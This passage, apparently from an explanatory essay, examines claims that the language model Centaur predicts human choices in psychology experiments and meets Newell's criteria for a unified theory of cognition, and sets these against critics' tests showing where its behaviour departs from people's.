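Centaur, which was included in the potion-brewing study, is a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), its developers claim that it predicts new participants' choices better than specialized psychological models do. They also claim that it meets nine of the twelve criteria that the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed for a unified theory of cognition, more than any previous model. They don't claim that it explains how human behaviour develops or evolved, and they are undecided about whether it has a sense of self.

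Centaur can meet some of these criteria without taking human steps, even though they sound as if they concern the decision process. One is that a model must operate in real time. Centaur needs about 30 minutes to simulate an experiment that takes a person about 20, but similar totals don't show that individual decisions take similar amounts of time, let alone that they involve the same steps. Another criterion is that the brain could implement the model. The developers argue that the brain could implement Centaur because its internal activity helps predict people's brain activity, although they accept that its architecture is clearly different from a brain's.

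The comparison with psychological models also favoured Centaur in one respect. For choices between options with several attributes, the competing model was a weighted sum with one set of weights for all participants. Centaur received each participant's earlier choices in its prompt, so it could adjust its predictions to that person. Its developers say it has to infer what the person is like to predict well. Some of its advantage may therefore come from having more information about each person. A weighted sum with separate weights for each participant, estimated from the same earlier choices, would be a fairer comparison.

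Critics have tested Centaur in other ways and found that it behaves differently from people. In a 2025 test of digit memory by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, Centaur could repeat as many as 256 digits, while people can usually repeat about seven. A group led by Sabrina Namazova let Centaur carry out experiments without a real person's earlier choices to go on, and its behaviour then differed systematically from people's. In Schröder and colleagues' study of reworded moral scenarios, Centaur too departed from people when a small change of wording altered the meaning.

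The developers acknowledge that Centaur only covers experiments that can be put into words. Psychologists explain people's scores on the digit test by a limit on short-term memory. A model with the same limit would also fail on longer lists, whether or not it had seen examples of them. The test is therefore fair, even though nobody in the training data had repeated anything like 256 digits and any model can predict people's behavior badly so far outside its data.

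Accurate predictions can still help researchers find out how people decide. Centaur's developers gave DeepSeek-R1 each participant's choices from one experiment and asked it to describe the strategy behind them in under 200 words. The description may be wrong, as Psychologist D's account of his own method may have been. But researchers can turn it into a formula and test it on new choices, including cases where a rule and a weighted sum give different answers, such as an applicant with a high income and low savings.
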